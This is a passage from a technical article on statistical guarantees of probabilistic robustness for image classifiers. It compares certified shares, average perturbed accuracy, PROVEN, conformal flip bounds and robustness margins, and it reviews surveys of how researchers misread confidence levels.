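In practice, p is unknown and must be estimated from the 700 passes, which come from one draw of 1,000 images and one set of perturbations for each. If the images are a random sample from the population and each gets its own perturbations, the number of passes is binomial with probability p. The tester can therefore apply the exact binomial method again, to images instead of copies. With 700 passes in 1,000, the 95% lower limit on p is 67.5%, and the bound on P falls from 68.4% to 65.8%. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but more conservative, and lowers the bound on P to about 64%.

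This last 95% is the confidence level for the percentage itself. If the tester repeatedly drew new images and perturbations and recalculated the bound, it would be at or below the true share at least 95% of the time. The tester could set this level to 99% and leave α at 5% for the individual images.

Cohen and colleagues had already proved a lower bound with the correct denominator in 2019. Theirs concerns a fixed test set, so only the perturbations are random. If Y of the m images pass, the share that are truly robust is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no smaller than

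(1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

The last two terms allow for an unusually high number of false certificates by chance. If 700 of 1,000 images pass and α and ρ are both 5%, the formula gives 66.5%, which applies only to those 1,000 images.

Cohen and colleagues leave this correction out of their main results and show on 500 ImageNet images that it is negligible at α = ρ = 0.1%. For a certified share of 46%, one of the values they report on ImageNet, the formula gives 45.0%. The correction is small mainly because it does not account for the choice of images, which is a larger source of error. At the same 99.9% confidence, a sample of 500 images adds a margin of almost seven percentage points to any statement about the population.

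### How the settings raise a score

Mu and Lim point out that choosing a higher κ or α inflates the reported score. A higher κ raises it in two ways, since more inputs count as robust and those that already did become easier to certify. A higher α leaves the inputs as they are and makes the test more lenient. The following shares are for a single classifier, again with 90% of images at a failure rate of 2% and the rest at 6%, always tested with 59 copies per image:

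| κ | α | Failures allowed | True robust share | Expected certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | no image can pass | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 90% | 28% |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 90% | 28% |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | 100% | 61% |
| 10% | 10% | 2 | 100% | 83% |

Raising α from 5% to 10% has no effect at κ = 5%, because it does not allow another failure. At κ = 10%, it allows another failure, and the score rises by 22 points. α matters less with large samples. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was "not very sensitive" to α when they drew 100,000 copies per image.

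Testing two models at different settings can reverse their ranking. Suppose a second classifier is worse than the first, with a failure rate of 3% on 80% of images and 8% on the rest. It scores 62% at κ = α = 10%. If the first classifier's published score of 28% was measured at κ = α = 5%, the worse model appears more than twice as robust. At equal settings the first classifier scores higher, by 28% to 13% at 5% and by 83% to 62% at 10%.

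Applying the lower bound to each score doesn't solve this problem. The bound still depends on α and the number of copies, although Mu and Lim present their lemma as a way of eliminating α. For the first classifier at κ = 10%, the correct lower bound is 59% at α = 5% and 81% at α = 10%. Both are valid, but they differ because the stricter test misses more robust images.

P still depends on the tolerance κ by definition. A lower bound on the share at κ = 5% is also a lower bound at κ = 10%, but the reverse is not true. Mu and Lim also try to remove κ by averaging over it. Without that averaging, models can be ranked fairly only if they are all tested with the same κ, α, number of copies and perturbation distribution. Mu and Lim's default of 10% for both κ and α is at the lenient end.

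### Probably Approximately Global robustness

A certified share gives the percentage of inputs that are robust but doesn't show which new inputs are likely to be robust. Blohm and colleagues address this with the network's own score for its answer (the largest of its outputs after they are scaled to add up to 1), which is available for any new input. They also measure robustness differently, by the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. This is a worst-case measure, with no tolerance for rare failures. It doesn't use the true label, so an input with a stable wrong answer counts as robust.

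The method records this distance and the score for every input in its random sample. A program called an oracle, which can be a formal verifier or an attack, determines the distance. Suppose someone claims that inputs with a score of at least t have no adversarial example closer than d. A counterexample is an input with a score of at least t and a distance below d. If the sample contains none, counterexamples are probably rare in the population.

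For one pair (t, d) chosen in advance, this would be an ordinary test with no failures allowed. Blohm and colleagues want the conclusion to hold for all pairs at once, but there are infinitely many pairs, so a Bonferroni correction is impossible. They instead use the simple shape of the sets of counterexamples. On a plot of distance against score, the counterexamples to each claim fill a corner region bounded by one vertical and one horizontal line. A large enough sample is probably an ε-net for these regions, meaning that it contains a point in every region whose probability is at least λ.

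The guarantee has two main parameters, which the paper writes as ϵ and δ. The first, called λ here to avoid confusion with the perturbation radius, limits how common undetected counterexamples can be. The second plays the part of α, as the probability that the sample is unlucky. A third number, w, is needed because a claim about inputs with high scores means little if there are hardly any of them. With probability at least 1 − α over the sample, every pair without a counterexample satisfies

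Pr( distance < d | score ≥ t ) < λ/w,

provided that t is low enough for the sample to show that at least a share w of inputs reach it.

With λ = 0.0001 and w and α both at 1%, the limit λ/w is 1% and the method needs 989,534 inputs. A single pair chosen in advance would need about 53,000 inputs for the same λ and the same share of α, so covering all pairs takes almost nineteen times as many. With λ = 0.0025 and w = 5%, the limit rises to 5% and the sample falls to 31,635 inputs.

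To apply the result to an unseen input, one looks up the smallest distance recorded among sampled inputs with at least the same score. For a random new input whose score is at least t, the chance that its distance is below the value recorded for t is less than λ/w. This bound applies to a random input from that group and does not certify any particular image. A single fragile input with a high score lowers the recorded distance for every lower score, whereas it would lower a certified share by only one image.

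Blohm and colleagues did not have a million independent images. They repeatedly picked images that they had held back from training and added a little Gaussian noise, which for CIFAR-10 means about 99 noisy versions of each image. The guarantee then applies to noisy versions of those images. They prove that it carries over to another population in a weaker form, with the limit

(λ + Λ)/(w − Λ),

where Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. With the stricter settings, a Λ of 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and at 0.5% the limit exceeds 100% and says nothing. Only differences in the distribution of distances and scores really matter, which may be much smaller than the differences between the images themselves, but the experiments have to show whether the guarantee survives.

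In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks, the results on the 10,000 ordinary test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs are 8.3% of the total, while α allows 1%. Blohm and colleagues suggest that one unrepresentative split of the data caused most of the violations in one group of runs, and that something similar happened in another. Without these two groups of 25 runs each, 5 violations remain in 180 runs, or 2.8%. Leaving out groups after seeing their results makes the method look better, but the raw figure may also be too harsh, because when only about 100 test images have a high enough score, two fragile ones are enough to exceed a limit of 1%.

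There were few violations. In the worst run for the largest network, which has almost ten million parameters, 9 of the 10,000 test images fell below the distance recorded for their score. A run on that network took 39 minutes on average if the network had ordinary training and about five hours if it had adversarial training.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the oracle. On handwritten digits, some runs used a verifier, which may underestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but does not overestimate it. All the CIFAR-10 runs used an attack, which can miss the nearest adversarial example and so overestimate the distance. Their guarantees therefore cover only the adversarial examples that this attack can find.

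## Attempts to remove the extra parameters

Certified shares can be compared only at the same settings, and Mu and Lim object that each extra parameter makes robustness more confusing to evaluate. One can try to avoid them by averaging over all failure rates, computing bounds on r(x) from the network's weights, or plotting robustness over a range of settings. A more recent proposal puts a single bound on the probability that an input is certified and its answer changes anyway.

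### Averaging over inputs and perturbations

The average perturbed accuracy, A, is the probability that a classifier gives the correct label to a random input with a random perturbation:

A = Pr(h(x + δ) = y) = 1 − E[r(x)],

where x, y and δ are all random and E is the average over inputs. It contains no κ, because nobody has to decide whether an individual input is robust, and no α, because it is a property of the classifier and not the result of a test. In effect, it is ordinary accuracy on a population of noisy inputs.

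*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) used the complement, 1 − A, to measure the robustness of a whole network. This measure is a special case of their statistically robust risk, which averages any chosen loss over random inputs and perturbations. Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where the noise varies with each hospital's equipment. A network could have worst-case robustness on 80% of images while random noise often causes it to misclassify the other 20%. Wang and colleagues would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it has worst-case robustness on far fewer images.

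Training for a low statistically robust risk also takes little extra computation, since engineers only have to add fresh noise to each training image. In theory, the gains should carry over to new images better than gains in worst-case robustness do. The paper's bound on the gap between training and test performance grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while the corresponding bound for worst-case robustness grows with the square root of that size.

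Mu and Lim call A "Tower robustness", after the tower law of probability, which lets us average first over the perturbations of each input and then over the inputs. This connects A with P, the true share of inputs with r(x) ≤ κ. An input that meets the tolerance contributes between 1 − κ and 1 to the average, and any other input contributes between 0 and 1 − κ. Therefore

(1 − κ)P ≤ A ≤ P + (1 − κ)(1 − P) = 1 − κ(1 − P).

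A equals the lower limit if every robust input has a failure rate of exactly κ and all the others always fail. It comes close to the upper limit if the robust inputs never fail and the others have failure rates barely above κ.

P can be higher than A. For example, if every input has a failure rate of 5%, P is 100% at κ = 5%, but A is 95%. This is why Mu and Lim warn that probabilistic robustness may overestimate Tower robustness.

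### Mu and Lim's experiments

To calculate a lower limit on A, Mu and Lim replace P with their own lower bound on it, which comes from the certified share p and has the wrong sign in its denominator. The result is

A > (1 − κ)(p − α)/(1 + α).

They calculated this limit for six networks: one trained ordinarily, three trained with different forms of adversarial training, one with conditional value-at-risk and one for provability. The test sets were 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255 and 10,000 handwritten digits at radius 0.1, and κ and α were both 10% by default. On CIFAR-10, the lower limit was highest for the network trained with conditional value-at-risk, at over 90.6%, followed by standard adversarial training at slightly above 80%. On the digits, the limit was high for every network except those trained ordinarily or for provability.

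The CIFAR-10 figures cannot come from the default settings. Even if every image passed, the printed formula would give 0.9 × 0.9/1.1, or 73.6%, and the correct denominator, 1 − α, would raise that to only 90%. If κ and α are equal, both must be below about 3.3% for the printed formula to exceed 90.6%. Mu and Lim explain that smaller settings can raise the limit, but they quote these figures without giving κ and α.

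The figure is also surprisingly high. Robey and colleagues reported scores of 88.55% at κ = 1% and 91.45% at κ = 10% for their network, and with those scores (1 − κ)P stays below 90.6% at every κ. If the figure is right, Mu and Lim's network must be somewhat more robust than the original.

They also report that lowering κ raises the limit more than lowering α does, but their printed formula suggests the opposite. In that formula, if every image passes, reducing α from 10% to 1% raises the limit from 73.6% to 88.2%, while the same reduction in κ raises it only to 81.0%. With 1 − α in the denominator, κ would have the larger effect, so the plotted values may come from a correct version of the formula.

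### Whether κ and α really disappear

Mu and Lim conclude that they have eliminated both parameters, and that testers can choose convenient values and still compare models fairly. A itself contains neither parameter, but the lower limit contains both. Consider again the classifier with a failure rate of 2% on 90% of images and 6% on the rest, for which A is 97.6%. Even if unlimited copies revealed P exactly, the limits would depend on κ:

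| κ | True share P | Lower limit on A | Upper limit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 90% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| 6% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

As κ increases, the lower limit jumps when κ reaches a failure rate that many images share, then falls until the next jump. Reducing κ from 10% to 6% raises the limit, but reducing it further to 5% lowers the limit by 8.5 points.

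Like certified shares, these limits can therefore rank models wrongly if the settings differ. The worse classifier from the earlier comparison (error rates of 3% on 80% of images and 8% on the rest) has an average perturbed accuracy of 96.0%. Its lower limit is 90% at κ = 10%, while the better classifier's is 85.5% at κ = 5%. A tester could try many values of κ and report the highest limit, but would then have to correct for the number of values tried.

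With few copies per image, the upper limit on A can be too low, because it relies on the same assumption about missed certificates as the upper bound on P. For the first classifier at κ = α = 5% and 59 copies per image, Mu and Lim's formulas give a range of 20.4% to 96.5% for A, but the true value is 97.6%.

A much simpler way to estimate A is to draw one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images and calculate the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of A with at least 95% probability. If A is near 97.6%, an exact binomial interval is narrower, at about ±0.3 points. This method requires 10,000 runs of the classifier, compared with at least 220,000 at Mu and Lim's default settings, which require a minimum of 22 copies of each image.

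Wang and colleagues likewise found that one perturbation per input is often accurate enough. Most of the average error comes from a small number of fragile inputs, so imprecise estimates for the others hardly matter, and over a large dataset the errors in individual estimates tend to cancel. A tester who can do more runs should use them on new images if possible, because more perturbed copies of the same images do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images.

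This estimate needs neither κ nor a significance level for each image. It still needs a confidence level for the margin of error, because the tester sees only a sample. Mu and Lim's limits also need one, because they take p from the test images without any margin for the choice of those images.

### What an average hides

The main objection to an average, including the average success rate in PRBench, is that it doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly across inputs or concentrated on a few. Either could be true of the preferred network in the hospital example. If its failures were evenly spread, scanning each patient three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate from 5% to at most 0.7%. If they were concentrated, the same patients would be misdiagnosed on every scan.

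A second perturbation of each image is enough to distinguish these two cases. The probability that both perturbed copies of a random image fail is E[r(x)²], which is 0.25% if failures are evenly spread and 5% if one image in twenty always fails. With 10,000 images, the tester would expect about 25 double failures in the first case and 500 in the second.

The average also limits how many inputs can exceed a tolerance. Rearranging the upper limit on A gives

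1 − P ≤ (1 − A)/κ.

If A is 99.5%, for example, at most 10% of inputs can have a failure rate above 5%. This bound is useful only when A is very high. At A = 97.6%, up to 48% of inputs could exceed that failure rate.

An advantage of the average is that it can combine proofs with statistical tests. An input for which a verifier has proved worst-case robustness contributes 1 to A, and one that is only probabilistically robust contributes at least 1 − κ. If D is the share of proved inputs and Q the share of inputs that are robust but unproved, then

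A ≥ D + (1 − κ)Q.

Mu and Lim combined the two in this way for the network trained for provability, but its lower limit was still among the lowest.

### Calculating the failure rate from the network

If we can calculate bounds on r(x) from the network's weights, we don't need a sample, so we don't need α. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calculates such bounds using existing worst-case verifiers.

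Suppose the network labels an image as class c. For some other class t, let the margin g(x) be the output score for c minus the score for t. The network changes its answer to t only if the margin falls to zero or below. A verifier such as CROWN finds two linear functions that enclose the margin throughout the neighbourhood:

g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x).

The verifier then looks for the smallest value of g_L, and if this is positive, no perturbation can change the answer from c to t. Weng and colleagues instead calculate how often g_L is positive. If X is a randomly perturbed copy of the image, then g(X) must be positive whenever g_L(X) is, so

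Pr(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ Pr(g(X) > 0) ≤ Pr(g_U(X) > 0).

The distribution of g(X) is hard to calculate for a deep network, but g_L(X) is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. This sum is normally distributed under Gaussian noise, and if the noise is instead independent and bounded, concentration inequalities bound the probability that the sum falls far below its mean. For a correctly classified image with ten possible classes, we can bound r(x) by adding the failure probabilities for the nine wrong classes. The linear functions are valid only within the neighbourhood, so for Gaussian noise we must also add the probability that a draw falls outside it.

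The classifier that adds up 784 pixels is already linear, so it shows what the treatment of the noise contributes. If the picture's total is k standard deviations of the random shift above the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure rate by exp(−k²/6). For k = 5, this bound is 1.6%, while the true rate is about 3 in 10 million. The bound falls to 0.01% at k = 7.4, whereas worst-case robustness requires k = 48.5, so the probabilistic certificate for the same picture would cover a radius about 6.5 times as large as the worst-case certificate.

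The gains for real networks are smaller, probably in part because the linear functions fit the margin less closely over a larger neighbourhood. The abstract of the conference version of *PROVEN* (2019) reports certificates around 1.8 times as strong as CROWN's and 3.5 times as strong as those of CNN-Cert, another verifier. The earlier preprint reports improvements of up to 78.9% over the worst case for small networks and up to 32.8% for large ones. The method adds almost no computing time, because the verifier has already found the coefficients of the linear functions.

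Weng and colleagues give these certificates a "confidence level" of 99.99%. In the terms used here, this is 1 − κ with κ = 0.01%, not the confidence level of a statistical test. To certify the same κ by sampling at α = 5%, a tester would need 29,956 copies without a failure.

Calculated limits can be too loose to decide whether r(x) is above or below κ. Branch and bound is one way to tighten them. A program divides the neighbourhood into parts and calculates limits on the margins for each one. If all the lower limits are positive, the whole part is correctly classified, and if the upper limit for some wrong class is negative, the whole part fails. The program divides the undecided parts again. Under uniform noise, r(x) is at least the share of the volume in failing parts, and at most that share plus the undecided share. The program can stop as soon as both numbers are on the same side of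 κ.

Branch and bound is practical when the perturbation has few dimensions. If the perturbation is a rotation between −10 and 10 degrees, dividing the range into 1,000 parts makes each only 0.02 degrees wide. For noise on 784 pixels, just halving each pixel's range gives 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, about 10²³⁶. The program then has to choose carefully which dimensions to split, and a large undecided volume may remain.

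### Curves instead of a single setting

A tester who does not want to choose κ can plot P for every κ from 0 to 100%. The area under this curve is the average perturbed accuracy:

A = ∫₀¹ Pr(r(x) ≤ κ) dκ.

In a sense, averaging keeps κ and gives every possible tolerance the same weight, including tolerances of 50% or 90% that hardly anyone would accept. Tolerances below 10% can contribute at most 10 points to A. The curve also shows whether failures are spread out or concentrated, which A alone does not.

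Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, use a distribution to avoid choosing the perturbation radius ε. For each correctly classified image, they look for the largest radius within which no perturbation changes the answer. These radii form the distribution, and the robustness margin is the radius that all but a permitted share of images reach. In their hypothetical example with a permitted share of 5%, the margin is 0.44. For the same network, only 8% of images are robust at the conventional radius of 2, which shows little about how close the other images come to being robust.

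The permitted share is a new parameter. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that it is easier to choose than a radius, because engineers are used to setting acceptable error rates. The permitted share is a share of inputs, so it is comparable to 1 − P, not to κ. The method allows no misclassified perturbations within the margin.

A confidence level is also still necessary, because the radii come from a sample of images. The simplest lower limit on the margin is the smallest radius in the sample. For a permitted share of 5%, this limit requires at least 59 images to reach 95% confidence, the same as the number of copies in the earlier test. In the experiments, an estimator that made no assumption about the distribution needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while one that assumed a log-normal distribution needed 100.

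Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot robustness against noise strength. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the network's class probabilities and the correct answer, rather than by counting misclassifications. For networks that predict a number, they use the mean squared error. At each noise level, they look for the smallest upper bound that holds for the average test-set error with probability 1 − α, where α = 5%.

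The probability is over the noise, so α, which Levene and Harris call the significance, is the share of noise draws for which the error may exceed the limit. It is closer to a tolerance than to the significance level of a test, and it would remain in the definition even if they could calculate the limit exactly.

Their robustness curve shows this limit as a multiple of the error without noise. They measure noise in standard deviations of each input feature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and fit an S-shaped function to the results. To compare datasets, they calculate an index from the fitted curves. The table shows the resulting order alongside the noise level at which the limit reaches twice the original error, with noise on all numeric features:

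| Dataset | Rank by the index | Noise at which the limit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1 | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 2 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | 4 | above 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 0.15 |

The top-ranked network is the first to reach twice its original error. This can happen because the index removes each curve's vertical scale and compares only the shapes. The fitted curve for deaths from cancer levels off at 242 times the original error, but that level does not affect its rank.

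Dividing by the original error also penalises accurate networks. The digit classifier has a Brier score of 0.0137 without noise. Even doubled, that is only about a quarter of the heart disease network's noise-free score of 0.1059. The curves show how noise level affects one network, but the index is a poor basis for ranking networks.

### Bounding the chance of a certified flip

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) replaces κ and α with a single probability, β. Kalita and Singh apply six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blurring and JPEG compression. An image flips if any of these alters the network's answer. They want the probability that an image is certified but flips to be at most β.

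The certificate depends on the margin, which here is the gap between the network's two highest output scores before any change to the image. For the answer to flip, the scores of the winning class and some other class must move towards each other by at least the margin. The smallest movement that can achieve this moves each of them by half the margin, which gives a total Euclidean length of margin/√2. A flip is therefore impossible if

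margin > √2 · (length of the movement in the scores).

Kalita and Singh measure this movement on a calibration set to avoid measuring it for every new image. For each of n calibration images, they calculate R, which is √2 times the largest movement under the six changes. They use the m-th smallest value of R as a threshold, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. A new image gets a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. Checking a new image takes only one run of the network, and the calibration images need no labels.

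A certified image can flip only if its R is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. (The proof requires only that the values be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.) The probability that R exceeds the threshold is then at most (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), which is no more than β.

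Using n + 1 instead of n corrects for the finite sample. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 5%, the threshold is the 951st value and the probability is at most 50/1,001, or 4.995%. The 950th value would give 5.09%, which exceeds β. With fewer than 19 images at this β, m is larger than n, so the method cannot certify any image.

Kalita and Singh tested the method in 84 runs, with seven kinds of network on four datasets and three random seeds each. The last column of the table is β divided by the average share certified:

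| β | Share certified | Certified and flipped | Limit on flips among certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 22% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 34% |

The share of certified images that flipped did not exceed β in any run. However, β limits the joint probability over all images, so it permits a much higher flip rate among the certified ones. At β = 5%, more than a fifth of them could flip without violating the guarantee. Only about one in a thousand flipped, because a flip requires the scores to move in an especially unfavourable direction.

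At β = 5%, the share of images certified was 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs. When Kalita and Singh calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones, at most 0.8% were certified. None of the certified answers flipped, but the guarantee does not cover a change from clean to corrupted images. It also covers only whether the network's answer changes, so a consistently wrong answer can be certified.

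Kalita and Singh also bound the flip probability for each type of change, given an image's margin. The bound is the share of calibration images whose scores moved far enough to make a flip possible at that margin, plus an allowance for the finite sample. The allowance comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error across a whole estimated distribution at once. With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, it is about 3.9 percentage points.

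For the convolutional networks, the correction raised the average limit from 22.9% to 26.8%, while the observed flip rate was 5.4%. The corrected limit was at least as high as the observed flip rate in all 5,040 groups of images with similar margins. Using the limit this way assumes that images with large and small margins move by similar amounts. The data support this for convolutional networks, where the correlation between margin and movement was only −0.02.

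The guarantee based on β alone averages over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. An engineer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold may have drawn a set that makes it too low. With 1,000 images and the 951st value as the threshold, the chance that more than 5% of future images have an R above it is nearly one half. To be 95% confident that at most 5% do, the engineer has to use the 962nd value instead, and must again state two percentages, the confidence level and the share of images.

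## Putting a two-level guarantee into words

The wording of a guarantee with two percentages has to make clear what each one refers to. Specialists sometimes get this wrong, even in papers whose tests are sound, and surveys of researchers suggest that many readers would not notice the mistake.

### A certified share turned upside down

Zhang and colleagues word the guarantee well for a single image. The *PRoA* preprint gives the example of a tester who wants over 99.9% confidence that adversarial examples make up less than 1% of an image's neighbourhood. But their wording for a whole set of images has problems.

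They tested 500 ImageNet photographs under random rotation, with κ = 5% and α = 0.01%, and certified 57.8% of them for a 50-layer network. They describe this as 99.99% confidence that 57.8% of the photographs each have "a chance of more than 5%" of producing an adversarial example. This reverses the result, because the certified images are the ones for which that chance is at most 5%.

Reading the certified share as the share of fragile images would also reverse the ranking of the networks. In a separate comparison of four networks under rotation, with α = 10⁻¹⁰, the same network had the highest certified share, 54%, and another had the lowest, 41%. Under that reading, the network with 41% would be the best of the four. The remaining 42.2% in the first experiment includes robust images that did not pass, so it is not the share of fragile images either.

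The 99.99% is also in the wrong place. It describes the test on each image, but the sentence applies it to the percentage as a whole, which also depends on which 500 images Zhang and colleagues happened to draw. By the exact binomial method, 289 passes out of 500 support the claim that at least about 54% of such images are robust, at 95% confidence. At 99.99% confidence, they support only about 49%. A correct version would be:

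PRoA certified 57.8% of 500 randomly chosen images as having a failure rate of at most 5% under random rotation. An image with a higher failure rate had at most a 0.01% chance of passing.

Elsewhere in the preprint, Zhang and colleagues get the direction right. They report that 67% of CIFAR-10 images have a failure rate below 5% under random scaling. But they claim a confidence of 1 − 10⁻³⁰ in this share, which they measured on 1,000 images, and another random sample of that size would typically give a result one or two percentage points away.

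The names of the hypotheses can also mislead. Mu and Lim's null hypothesis is that the image is not robust, so α limits the chance of certifying an image that isn't robust. Zhang and colleagues call robustness the null hypothesis. Since a significance level normally limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, a reader could interpret their α as the risk of rejecting a robust image. PRoA's margin of error limits both risks, so the naming doesn't affect its certificates.

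### Three probabilities in one sentence

Mu and Lim complain that the practical guarantee has become too confusing. They illustrate this with a sentence that begins "the probability of that the probability that the probability of misclassification". In that sentence, the innermost probability must be below the tolerance, and the middle one must be at least "a significance level".

That last comparison uses the wrong number. With α at 5%, the middle probability should be at least 95%, the confidence level, but the sentence as printed requires only 5%.

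The three probabilities come from the choice of input, the sample of perturbations and the single perturbation. It is easier to keep them apart if each has its own sentence:

> The score is the share of random inputs that pass a test. The test is meant to pass inputs on which the classifier errs under at most a fraction κ of random perturbations. An input on which it errs more often passes with probability at most α.

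In their table of definitions, Mu and Lim state that if an input meets the condition with α, the probability that it is not robust is at most α. This reverses the conditional probability, because α limits the probability that a non-robust input meets the condition.

Simplifying can also lose information. In the lay summary of their paper, Blohm and colleagues write that they work out how many examples are enough for "a desired level of certainty". That phrase could refer to their guarantee's limit on how common counterexamples are or to its limit on the chance of an unlucky sample.

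### What surveys of researchers found

Mu and Lim's reversal is one of the most common errors in statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such results, with over 15,000 participants, including students, researchers, doctors and statisticians.

In one of these studies, from 1986, Michael Oakes gave 70 academic psychologists a statistically significant result and six false statements about it. The psychologists accepted three of these statements at rates of 60% to 86%. One of the six was that anyone who rejects the null hypothesis knows the probability that this decision is wrong. Reading α as the probability that a certificate is false is the equivalent mistake about a robustness test.

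Training helps only a little. In a later study with the same six statements, 80.0% of methodology instructors, 89.7% of research psychologists and all the psychology students made at least one error. In another study, participants answered whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists and 10.7% of the medical doctoral students answered both questions correctly.

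The best-known survey on confidence intervals is by Rink Hoekstra and colleagues, from 2014. Respondents read that a fictional professor had reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They then judged six statements, all of which Hoekstra and colleagues considered false. One of them gave the true mean a 95% chance of being inside the professor's interval.

The 442 first-year psychology students accepted an average of 3.51 of the six statements, the 34 master's students 3.24, and the 118 researchers 3.45, so experience made practically no difference. Only about 2% of respondents rejected all six, compared with the 1.6% expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each answer. In two later Chinese surveys, about 90% of 362 people and 91–94% of 1,479 people accepted at least one false statement.

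Researchers also overestimate how reliably results repeat. Geoff Cumming and colleagues found that many expect a 95% confidence interval to contain about 95% of the means from future repetitions. The true figure is about 83.4%, because both the original mean and the new one vary from sample to sample.

The gap can be much wider with robustness certificates. An image with a failure rate of 2% passes the 59-copy test only about 30% of the time, so repeat tests will often fail to reproduce even a correct certificate at 95% confidence. A reader who expects the image to pass 95% of repeat tests might conclude that the first tester made a mistake.

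### Were the questions fair?

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that Hoekstra's design exaggerates misunderstanding. Respondents had to answer every question, with no "I don't know" option. All six statements were incorrect, so someone who agreed with everything out of ignorance looked the same as someone with a definite false belief.

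They also consider some of the statements ambiguous. One expresses 95% confidence that the true mean is within the professor's interval, which is close to how many textbooks put it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana accept that the mean is a fixed number, with no probability of being in one place or another, but they see the 95% as a property of the claim. If 95% of the balls in an urn are red, a ball drawn at random has a 95% chance of being red. Similarly, the claim that the mean lies in the calculated interval is one of a population of claims, one for each possible sample, and 95% of them are true.

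They repeated the survey with 313 first-year students and 158 master's students in Madrid, and added two statements that they considered correct. The first-year students, who had not yet studied confidence intervals, accepted correct and supposedly false statements at about the same rate, roughly 65%. The master's students were more inclined to accept the correct ones.

Afterwards, 144 of the master's students marked the questions they would rather have skipped. Eighteen marked all eight and only fifteen marked none, so many of the original answers were probably guesses.

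Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich had already defended the respondents by pointing to alternative readings of the statements. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, the reply to them, draws on the answers to the sixth statement, which was that if the experiment were repeated many times, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. This makes no sense, because the true mean does not change between experiments. Yet respondents accepted it more often than the two statements that Miller and Ulrich thought a knowledgeable person might accept. Acceptance of those two did not increase with self-rated expertise. Among 151 respondents beyond their first year, the most common pattern, at 11%, was to accept all six.

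García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object that the sixth statement tests a more basic idea than confidence intervals. Even if they are right, someone who thinks the true mean varies between experiments will also misunderstand a certificate, in which the failure rate is fixed and the sample varies. The surveys probably overstate how many people hold a definite false belief, but they are better evidence that many people cannot tell a correct interpretation from an incorrect one.

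Even under the more generous reading, we cannot treat α as the share of certificates that are false. If every image has a failure rate of 6%, a 95% upper limit calculated from 59 copies is correct for about 97.4% of images. But only the other 2.6% receive a certificate at κ = 5%, and all of those certificates are false. The 95% confidence level applies to the limits for all images, not just to the few selected for certificates.

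Another objection from this debate, which *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* (2018) summarises, is that the generous readings leave out the reference class, the set of cases the probability applies to. A certificate can avoid this by stating that its confidence level refers to repeated samples of perturbed copies.

### Limits instead of pass marks

If a test reports only "certified" or "not certified", readers may also misread "not certified" as "not robust". Fiona Fidler found a similar mistake among Australian students. When they saw a non-significant result as a significance test, 39% took it to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

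To reduce this risk, testers can report the upper limit on each image's failure rate. With 59 copies, the limit is 4.95% for an image with no failures and 7.8% for an image with one. These limits show that the two results are close, although only the first image passes at κ = 5%.

Intervals help most when readers do not use them as significance tests. Coulson and colleagues showed published researchers two similar results, one significant and the other not. Among those who saw intervals, 94.7% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance recognised that the results were similar, compared with 40.0% of those who mentioned it. In another experiment, with 66 doctoral students, intervals reduced errors overall, but sudden jumps in belief around the significance threshold were more common than with p-values.

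Readers also confuse the strength of the evidence with the importance of the result. About a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. A confidence level of 99.99% may similarly make a classifier seem extremely robust, although the tolerance at that confidence level could be 1% or 10%.

This evidence is indirect because the 55 studies in the review are about research results, not robustness certificates, and Lytsy and colleagues excluded studies of laypeople. The studies also used such different questions that their error rates are hard to compare.

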